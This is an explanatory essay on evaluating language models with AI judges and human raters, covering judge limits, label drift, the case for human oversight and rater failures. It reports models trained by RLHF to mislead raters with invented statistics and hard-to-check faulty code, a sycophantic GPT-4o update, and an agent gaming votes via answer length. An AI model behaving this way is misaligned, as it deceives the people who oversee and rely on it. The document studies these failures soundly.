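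A developer can use its newest model to judge older ones, but it has no stronger model to judge the newest. The newest model's performance must also be measured precisely, because leading models often differ by only a few points. Suppose two models each succeed on about 95% of tasks and the developer tests them on separate random samples. Measuring the gap between them with a standard error of half a point takes about 3,800 reference labels per model. Adding a judge model no more accurate than the two being tested could reduce that to about 1,900 per model at best.

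Relying on the judge alone could even rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets those 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the judge marks the model correct. It therefore marks A correct on 95 questions and B on only 90, though B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when the models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some others.

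Their experiments used multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. Judges that gave pass-or-fail verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2. GPT-4 did not do so when it judged Llama 3 70B, even though that model was weaker. Probabilities were more useful than verdicts. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities, it slightly more than doubled the labels' value in judging Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. The factor-of-two limit can therefore be a fair but not strict guide when the judge is somewhat better than the model it judges.

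A developer can exceed this limit when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A specialised judge might achieve this, and on a task like factoring a checker would do even better. The theorem applies equally to cheap human raters, whose labels help little when the model is more accurate than they are. It therefore shows that developers need trusted labels for their best models, but not that people must supply them.

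### Giving the judge the right answer

A developer can also try to prevent a judge's errors by giving it a reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Financial professionals wrote the business questions and their answers, at about an hour per pair, including checks. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

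Five of the models acted as judges. Each judged with no reference answer, with a reference answer it had written itself, and with one written by a person. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair, measured by kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
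|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Human reference answers helped GPT-4o judge slightly better on questions it could already answer correctly and much better on those it could not. This may be why an earlier test of short-answer grading found little benefit from reference answers, since a judge gains less from them on easy questions it can already answer. Using GPT-4o's own answers as references made its judgments worse on the questions it had got wrong, because it was then comparing responses with a wrong answer. With human answers, even the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

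The benefit came mainly from the answers being correct rather than from who wrote them. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's expert-verified answers, with overlapping margins of error. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with human answers that the researchers had altered to be wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that experts can verify a model's answers instead of writing their own, but that some human effort is unavoidable. Their results show that verification can be enough. It is less certain that humans must do it, because an automated checker or a reliable outside record that established the same answers should help the judge just as much. Some reliable check is still necessary. When the researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark, they found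 15 that were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

Current models would answer more of these questions correctly and so need less help judging the answers. But they would still have the same difficulty with questions that are too hard for them, which are often the questions that matter when testing a stronger model.

### A judge that agrees with itself

Developers sometimes run a judge twice and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of reliability. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, provide a useful comparison. They had GPT-4o rate remarks that surgeons made to trainees during operations, using a five-point scale for each of six qualities. Two people with knowledge of surgery rated 30 of the same remarks. These are the kappas for three of the qualities, with partial credit for near misses:

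| Quality | Two AI runs | AI and the average of two people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Clarity | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Actionability | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Across all six qualities, the AI runs agreed with each other at 0.92 to 1.00, but with people at only 0.54 to 0.79. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so near-identical results were expected. Agreement between runs does not show that the ratings are accurate, because a model can repeat the same error each time.

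Poor agreement between runs is a useful warning, though. If two runs give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts on 10% of outputs, one of them must be wrong on each of those outputs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 95%. Good agreement removes only this reason for doubt.

The comparison with people is better evidence for the AI ratings. On four of the six qualities, GPT-4o agreed with the average human score more closely than the two people agreed with each other. This is partly because averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks. The sample was also small, at 30 remarks. The two people agreed so little on timeliness that their ratings are doubtful as reference labels.

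### How long the labels last

A reference answer can help a judge assess every future model until the facts behind it change, as when an accounting rule is revised. A human verdict on one model's output is less reusable, because the next model will write something different. Krumdick and colleagues could reuse their reference answers with a seventh model, but they would need experts to mark its answers before measuring how well the judges graded them. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making that relies on expert evaluators, reports that as the original experts become unavailable, adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study.

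Reusing an old correction is risky. Suppose a judge passes 80% of the outputs of both model A and model B, and the developer has human labels only for A, which show that the judge's pass rate was 3 points too high. Applying the same correction gives both models 77%. If the judge's pass rate for B was only 1 point too high, B's true figure is 79%, and the developer has missed a real 2-point improvement over A. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even moderate differences in judge error between models can materially distort results, and that they distort comparisons between models more than the score of a single model.

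Judges that developers have trained for the job can also become less accurate as the models they assess improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, each with three methods, on pairs of answers from older, weaker models. On mathematics problems, all nine judges were less accurate with answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But training on the newer answers improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The correct verdicts came from stored answers to the problems, so renewing the labels required no new human ratings in this case.

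A judge can become less reliable even if neither it nor the model changes. Users might start asking a chatbot about a new tax, or the company might change its policy on medical advice. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the resulting loss of agreement with people "judge drift" and treats keeping a judge up to date as ongoing maintenance. To detect drift, people have to label some of the new cases.

When a developer uses another company's model as its judge, the model may change without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since the items and labels never change, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. This makes good use of old labels, but it can't show how the judge handles kinds of output missing from the set.

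Developers therefore need new labels whenever the model, the judge's task or the mix of requests changes substantially, rather than on fixed dates. A developer that released ten versions a year and tested each on three tasks, with 400 labels per test, would need 12,000 labels a year. At five minutes each, the labelling would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year for one person. If each label took an expert an hour, as comparisons of professional work did in OpenAI's GDPval test, the labelling would occupy six or seven experts all year. If each test included 100,000 outputs, the AI judge would score three million in the same year.

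## The safety argument for keeping people as the source of judgement

If an AI judge could predict human verdicts very accurately, it would need few new labels, so calibration gives only a practical reason to keep asking people. The safety argument tries to show that people would still matter. It has four premises:

1. An AI system is safe only if it acts in ways that the people it affects would accept.
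2. The evidence of what people accept comes from people.
3. A model that predicts this evidence can drift away from it without detecting the change.
4. People have a claim to decide how such systems treat them, and no prediction of their decision can satisfy that claim.

The conclusion of the safety argument is that people should remain the source of judgement about how AI systems behave. The argument relies mainly on two of the four functions of a rating, reporting preferences and deciding standards. Under this argument, models can do nearly all the rating, provided that people's own verdicts keep correcting them.

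### Acceptance and the evidence for it

An engineer might object that safety has nothing to do with acceptance. A bridge is safe if it stays up, whatever drivers think of it. People accept some harmful things, such as flattering advice, and reject some harmless ones. Users can also approve of help that hurts someone else. A man who asks a chatbot for his ex-partner's new address will be pleased with an answer that puts her in danger.

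The premise holds if it makes acceptance necessary for safety but not sufficient, and if "the people it affects" includes the ex-partner. Acceptance also has to mean what people would accept if they understood what the system was doing, because raters can be deceived. Even the bridge fits this reading, since engineers build to an acceptable risk of collapse and somebody had to choose that figure. But actual ratings can establish less as the premise depends more on what people would accept with full understanding.

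A defender of AI feedback could accept all this and reply that people have already provided evidence of their judgements. Laws, court rulings, novels and online arguments contain far more evidence of what people accept than any set of ratings does, and a language model has processed much of this material in pretraining. What people buy and sell is also evidence. This is a good argument against hiring raters to repeat what is already on record.

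Relying on existing texts works less well for questions that nobody has yet had reason to write about. One example is whether an AI agent negotiating a refund may hint that its customer is ill. Old texts contain relevant principles about honesty, but those principles conflict, and the people who wrote them were not thinking of a machine that could make the same hint to a million shops. On this point, the evidence supports asking people about new questions, but not about everything.

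Somebody has to collect people's current views to detect drift, though a small sample may be enough. A model can report low confidence, compare its verdicts with those of other models, and refer doubtful cases to people. These checks help when an error produces low confidence or disagreement between models. But a model may give an outdated opinion with high confidence, and other models trained on the same texts may agree with it.

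### A model that predicts everyone's ratings

A hypothetical model predicts how any adult in a country would rate any answer. It is right 99.5% of the time on a random sample of this year's cases, and its developer wonders whether to stop collecting ratings.

Using the prediction instead of a human rating would lose almost nothing in ordinary cases. Few people would give the same rating on different days that often, so the prediction might represent their settled view better than a single hurried rating. It would also be available immediately and cost almost nothing. Anyone who thinks human raters are essential for everyday answers has to explain what they would add.

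Random audits are less reliable for new kinds of request. The 99.5% accuracy figure applies to this year's mix of requests, and the errors might not be spread evenly. Suppose the model is wrong about every request of one new kind, in which people send AI agents to bargain with other people's agents, and right about all others. An audit of 400 random cases would contain about two of these requests on average, and about 13% of the time it would contain none. If they then grew to a fifth of all requests, accuracy would fall to about 80% although the model had not changed. The developer would do better to ask people about unfamiliar requests than to keep sampling at random.

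People also change their minds. If 70% of them accept a practice today and support falls by three points a year, a model frozen today will be 15 points off after five years. A model updated with recent news might predict the fall correctly, but its developer couldn't check the prediction without asking people again. The system may influence opinion too. A model that predicts people will come to rate blunt medical advice highly may help make that true by getting them used to it.

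Some opinions form only when somebody asks. A person with no view on bargaining agents might say yes at first, then hear about a neighbour who lost money and say no. The model could simulate the discussion and predict both answers, but the developer would still have to decide which answer counts.

Disagreement would remain a problem even if the model never made a mistake. Here are invented ratings, out of 10, that two groups would give to two policies for medical advice:

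| | Rating by 60 people | Rating by 40 people | Average | People who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt advice | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 60 |
| Gentle advice | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 40 |

Blunt advice wins a vote, while gentle advice has the higher average. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle whether to use the vote or the average. The developer could avoid the choice by giving each person the style they prefer, which an accurate model would make easy. But this doesn't work when one decision applies to everybody, such as which correction to show under a public post.

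So the developer could safely collect far fewer ratings but would have good reason not to stop. A few hundred well-chosen answers a month might reveal new kinds of error and shifts in opinion. They would also be the only way to know whether the model was still right 99.5% of the time.

### What ten AI agents did with people's votes

No real system predicts people nearly so well, but AI agents can already do most of the work of building an assistant and leave only the judging to people. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in September and October 2026. Ten leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each acted as a training agent. All ten started from the same pretrained NVIDIA model of about 30 billion parameters and had up to six days, 1,000 hours of processor time and $300 for calls to AI models. The agents chose the data, wrote the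 training code and decided which version to submit.

People then compared the resulting models on a website and at a conference. A visitor wrote a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Each agent then received the votes and the comparisons involving its own model, between 213 and 276 per agent. It had three more days to improve the model before people voted again in a second arena.

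Huang and colleagues calculated the ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, correcting for the length and formatting of answers. On their scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them. The researchers never compared models from the two stages directly, so they measured each one's rating gap to NVIDIA's own assistant version of the same model, which was in both arenas.

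Eight of the ten agents narrowed that gap. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, which would raise a model's share of the vote from 50% to about 54%. The table shows four of the agents. Benchmark progress runs from 0 for the pretrained model to 100 for NVIDIA's assistant, and answer lengths are medians in tokens.

| Training agent | Change in human rating | Change in benchmark progress | Answer length |
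|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 to 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 to 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 to 305 |

The gains can't be credited to the votes alone, because all ten agents received votes and none had three more days of training without them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that extra time might have produced some of the same improvement. The "eight of ten" result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because every gap depends on the same reference model. If the questions in the second arena happened to suit NVIDIA's assistant less well, all ten gaps would have shrunk.

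The agents' working records give better evidence that the votes were useful. Agents responded to incomplete answers, needless refusals and repetition they found in the comparisons. They also noticed what won votes. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first stage, and one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and pushed its model towards longer answers. Longer answers were probably better for the model trained by DeepSeek, which had often answered in only a sentence or two. But the model trained by Step gained almost 100 points with no change in length, and the one trained by Astra kept its place with much shorter answers.

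Across the ten models, gains in human ratings had no clear link with gains on benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19). With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. Much of the MiniMax-trained model's drop on benchmarks also came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring programs expected, which human readers might not mind.

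A developer who wanted only to know which assistant people would like best might still have got most of the answer from an AI judge. WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chat answers, ranked the models almost exactly as people did in the first stage, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.79 in the second stage, though the drop may be due to chance.

Models that people rated more highly were not always safer. StrongREJECT tests whether a model gives usable answers to dangerous requests, so a higher score means a less safe model. The MiniMax-trained model's score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 while its human rating improved. Three other models that people rated more highly in the second stage, including the one trained by DeepSeek, became safer on the same test. The agents' instructions did not mention safety in either stage.

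This result is a problem for a simple version of the safety argument, since people supplied the verdicts and one model still became more dangerous. The voters judged answers to their own questions, and someone who wants help with a recipe learns nothing about how the model responds to a request for a weapon. Their approval was evidence that the model suited them, but the researchers needed a separate test, scored by an AI judge, to learn whether it was acceptable to others.

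### What users notice and AI judges miss

People often correct a chatbot during a conversation, though no one hired them to. If an AI judge could find the same faults unaided, these corrections would add nothing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions that a model made with and without a user's complaint.

The study used two kinds of material. For the controlled part, a model planted errors in 500 good answers and wrote feedback explaining how to fix each error. For example, it deleted the condition from a database command so that the command would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. The other part used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations, after an AI filter had removed purely personal requests, such as a wish for a vegan version of a recipe.

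The researchers then picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better:

| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% | 34% |
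| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so random guessing would not score 50%. Even so, it often preferred an answer that still contained the fault. When the planted error was the only difference, the judge chose the original answer over the damaged one at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the revisions also differed in other ways. Models made more changes to style when they had no feedback, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave these changes too much credit.

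The title is stronger than the experiments support. In the planted cases, the "user" was the model that had made the error, so it already had the answer. Those cases show that a judge can fail to recognise information it lacks, but not that people have that information. The real conversations are better evidence of that, but there an AI judge also decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its agreement with human annotators was poor (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors), so the 34% figure is quite uncertain.

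A stronger judge did better on planted errors that the small Qwen model could fix only with feedback: Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real fix about 81% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen. The blind spot seems to be largest when the judge is no more capable than the model it judges. Any developer testing its newest model is in this position, so users' complaints would be most valuable there. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also suggest that self-improvement can't provide this information, but that is speculation, since they trained no models.

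Some developers also replace the users, by having a language model play the customer while an AI agent tries to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares such simulations with 451 real people across 165 tasks. It reports that the 31 simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly more positive feedback, whereas people distinguished between aspects of quality.

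*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents' success rates with simulated users were too low on some tasks and too high on others, so a developer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. A developer relying on the simulation would have spent effort on the wrong tasks. The researchers had chosen American participants because they expected simulators to match Americans best.

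These simulators fall far short of the hypothetical model that is right 99.5% of the time. They will probably improve, and training them on records of real conversations should help. But both studies could measure the gap only because real people had done the same tasks.

### Notes that AI writes and people rate

The social network X runs a system in which AI does much of the writing and people make the final judgement. In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections or additions to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes too, with only people rating them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025.

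A note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. In simplified form, the scoring program fits the ratings with

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It learns all these values from the ratings. Suppose everyone in one camp finds a note helpful but only 20% of the other camp does. If the camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average and leniency are zero, a helpfulness of 0.6 and a slant of 0.4 fit exactly, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If 80% of the raters came from the first camp, 84% of all ratings would be favourable, but the note's helpfulness would still be 0.6, so a large camp can't get a note approved just by having more raters.

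That rule is one way to handle the disagreement between supporters of blunt and gentle advice, and it differs from both majority voting and averaging. People chose it, and no set of ratings could have shown that it was right.

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report how the arrangement worked in June 2026. They work for SpaceXAI, which built the largest AI writer and also employs the Community Notes team. This writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that raters accepted, while using only 22% of the ratings. People still wrote many of the notes. Of the posts with an accepted note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones.

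The AI writer also predicts ratings. One model estimates which posts are likely to get an accepted note, others reject weak drafts, and another withdraws notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. These predictions can keep a note from appearing but can't get one published, which effectively takes at least 10 human ratings.

The predictions are useful but far from good enough to replace the vote. Between 5% and 11% of the posts for which the AI writer submitted a note ended up with an accepted note, depending on how the post reached the writer. Raters did not necessarily reject the rest, since many notes on X get too few ratings for a verdict. But if X had published every draft that passed the filters, most would have appeared without the broad agreement that the system requires.

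Withdrawing notes early saves volunteers' time but has a small version of the drawback in the thought experiment. Nobody rates a note once it has gone, so nobody learns whether later raters would have liked it. X also eventually stops asking for people's judgement in a variant where AI drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that a note's status in this variant locks after two weeks without changes, so it would stay the same even if people changed their minds a month later.

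*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), an outside test, found that the AI writer had an acceptance rate of 13%, higher than that of about 85% of individual human writers. The rate for all human notes taken together was 18%. The comparison is rough because the AI notes arrived later and received fewer ratings.

Community Notes shows that people can keep a veto over a large volume of AI output by giving each item a few ratings. Miller and colleagues did not compare these human verdicts with an AI judge's, so it doesn't show that people judge better. X keeps human raters partly on the principle that users, not the company or an AI, should control which notes appear.

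### Whether a prediction can stand in for a decision

That principle is the part of the safety argument that better models can't weaken, but it is also the easiest to reject. If a model knows exactly what a person would decide, asking the person takes time and adds no information. People already let doctors and fund managers decide for them, and they would presumably be happy with a system that always made the choice they would have made.

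Even if a polling firm could forecast every vote without error, most people would still object to cancelling the election, because voting also gives a government its authority and lets voters remove it. Similarly, a patient who lets a doctor decide can take the decision back. A prediction of what people would choose neither confers authority nor lets them reverse a decision, unless someone adds a right to overrule it.

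The reply depends on a democratic view of authority and covers only decisions important enough to need the public's authority, which excludes details such as how many bullet points a chatbot should use. It also gives little support to rating as a job, because a company chooses its raters, writes their instructions and can dismiss them, so their verdicts don't carry that authority. Legislatures, representative panels and a user's right to opt out fit the argument much better.

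In November 2026, AI leaders disputed how far this claim extends. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in February for letting AI make decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

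Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" that machines will displace people as the driving force in society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

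Amodei rejected Axios's account of his views. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and saying that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days later, gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

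The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the whole AI industry is racing to build machines that replace people, and that nobody voted for this. On that view, asking the public how a finished system should behave comes too late, because the companies have already decided to build it.

Amodei and his rivals agree in their public statements that people should govern. It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. With a self-driving car, for example, crash records can show that it is safer than a human driver without anyone rating its driving, but not how much it should slow down near a school, where a lower speed makes every passenger's journey longer and an injury to a child less likely. An engineer, a regulator or voters could set that speed. If the car's software sets it by predicting what residents would choose,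 they may get the speed they wanted without having taken any part in the decision.

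## Where human raters fail, and what help can restore

The safety argument uses people's verdicts as evidence of what they would accept if they understood what a system was doing. A verdict is poor evidence when the answer fooled or flattered the rater, when raters hold different standards, or when the rater copied the verdict from an AI model. Developers can respond with assisted rating, in which AI helps a person judge. The AI may expose an error the person would have missed, but it may also introduce a new one.

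### Wrong answers that persuade

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They gave models two kinds of task with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

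Raters then judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The question-answering raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. The programming raters were ten students who knew Python. They had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output:

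| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes on general chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. When the reward was based on similar arguments, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

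After training, the models invented statistics that sounded authoritative, quoted selectively and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the earlier models often contradicted themselves. In programming, the students mostly checked the programs with a few simple tests of their own. The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests and were harder to read, so the students depended on their tests even more. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

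The time limit explains part of this. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as the raters had. The correct answers came from people who had no limit, so careful readers could still judge answers. The models were also small and are now old. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

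The experiment is therefore good evidence against training on hurried approval, but weak evidence that people can't recognise a right answer. A developer may not notice when approved answers are wrong, because spot checks by its own staff can fail for the same reason the ratings did. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

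### Ratings that reward flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised poor ideas, endorsed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The usual automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results, and it went ahead with the update.

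Human ratings helped cause the problem, but the only warning also came from people. A few testers who considered the model's behaviour as a whole noticed what users' approval of single answers had concealed. Testers presumably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little, so the case for OpenAI to listen was less clear at the time than it is in hindsight.

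People can distinguish flattery from accuracy when asked about each separately. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic model on questions that contained a misconception. A human annotator found the sycophantic model more validating in 77% of comparisons, but more accurate in only 7%. A thumbs-up combines the two judgements. Asking separately may help less on open-ended questions, where the study's main ratings showed no clear difference between the models.

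Flattery may also weaken a rater's resistance to a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to talk people into choosing particular answers. In one analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49, equivalent to a success rate of about 71% rather than 50%. The causation could run the other way, because persuaders may compliment people who are already starting to agree. AI persuaders used flattery more than humans did.

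### Experts with different standards

Better-qualified raters might resist both persuasion and flattery, but they can still disagree about what a good answer is. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study practised with their rubric for 90 minutes before scoring the 360 answers about mental health, but their reliability was still poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer states the limits of AI) to 0.295 for active listening. Values under 0.40 count as poor.

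Adding raters improves the reliability of their average. If one rater's reliability is r, then

reliability of the average of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all eight factors, r was 0.269, which gives a reliability of 0.525 for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. Averaging the ratings of nine psychiatrists would be enough to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability, but for boundaries it would take 32.

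However, a panel of 32 would only measure its own average standard more precisely. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one gave 163 a 2, so those answers average 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

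The low figures exaggerate the problem in some ways. If four capable models all write fairly similar answers, there is little real variation for raters to detect, and reliability falls even if their scores are close. A constant difference in strictness also lowers it, but would do no harm if raters compared pairs of answers, as they do in RLHF. (The stricter psychiatrist would then have had no preference about boundaries in most pairs.)

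Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed especially strongly on answers about suicide. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder, though it was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. These are small differences on a five-point scale. The dispute over reminders is more serious, because a chatbot either gives one or doesn't, and more measurement won't determine whether it should.

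### Ratings that come from AI

Raters can also fail by having AI make their judgements for them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that companies supplying raters to OpenAI dismissed several contractors for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI after losing interest in the job. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

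According to an internal document, the people who reviewed contractors' work were not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They were to look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work, and not to tell contractors what had aroused suspicion. Reviewers themselves could not use AI even to correct their grammar. The report doesn't show how common AI use is among contractors, because it relies on internal documents and accounts from a few anonymous contractors, and dismissals include only the people who were caught.

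Copying matters most when the human rating is meant to check an AI judge. In the earlier example, an AI judge passed 50 of 1,000 faulty answers, but only 10 of those also got past a less accurate person whose errors were unrelated. If that person copies the judge's verdict on 30% of the answers, the number that gets past both rises to

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22

The person's own accuracy also appears to improve, because the judge makes fewer mistakes. A developer who measured only accuracy might reward the copying.

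Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Such raters do less damage than one might expect. If honest raters pick the better answer 75% of the time and a tenth of raters choose at random, the better answer still receives 72.5% of the votes. If that tenth instead tries to pick the worse answer, with the same skill as the others, the better answer receives 70%. Collecting more ratings can overcome this kind of noise, but it can't remove a mistake that many raters copied from one model.

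### Critiques

A model's critique is meant to inform a rater's judgement, not replace it as copying does. The model lists possible faults in an answer, and the rater decides which are real. This works when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a reader may need an hour to discover that a report uses the wrong year's sales, but only a minute to check it once someone points to the page.

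OpenAI researchers found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped raters catch about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT on code in which people had planted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that weren't there, but people working with it reported false bugs less often than the model alone.

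Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of assisted rating did not test it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. The persuasion experiments give some reason for optimism about critics that check facts. Persuaders made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a critic that caught every false statement would have found something wrong in nearly all the conversations that misled people.

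A one-sided explanation can make matters worse. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person saw the answers in one of five forms:

| What the person saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
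|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Hearing arguments for and against an AI's answer helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Hearing only an argument in favour made them more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. People also rated these one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them after the answer was given.

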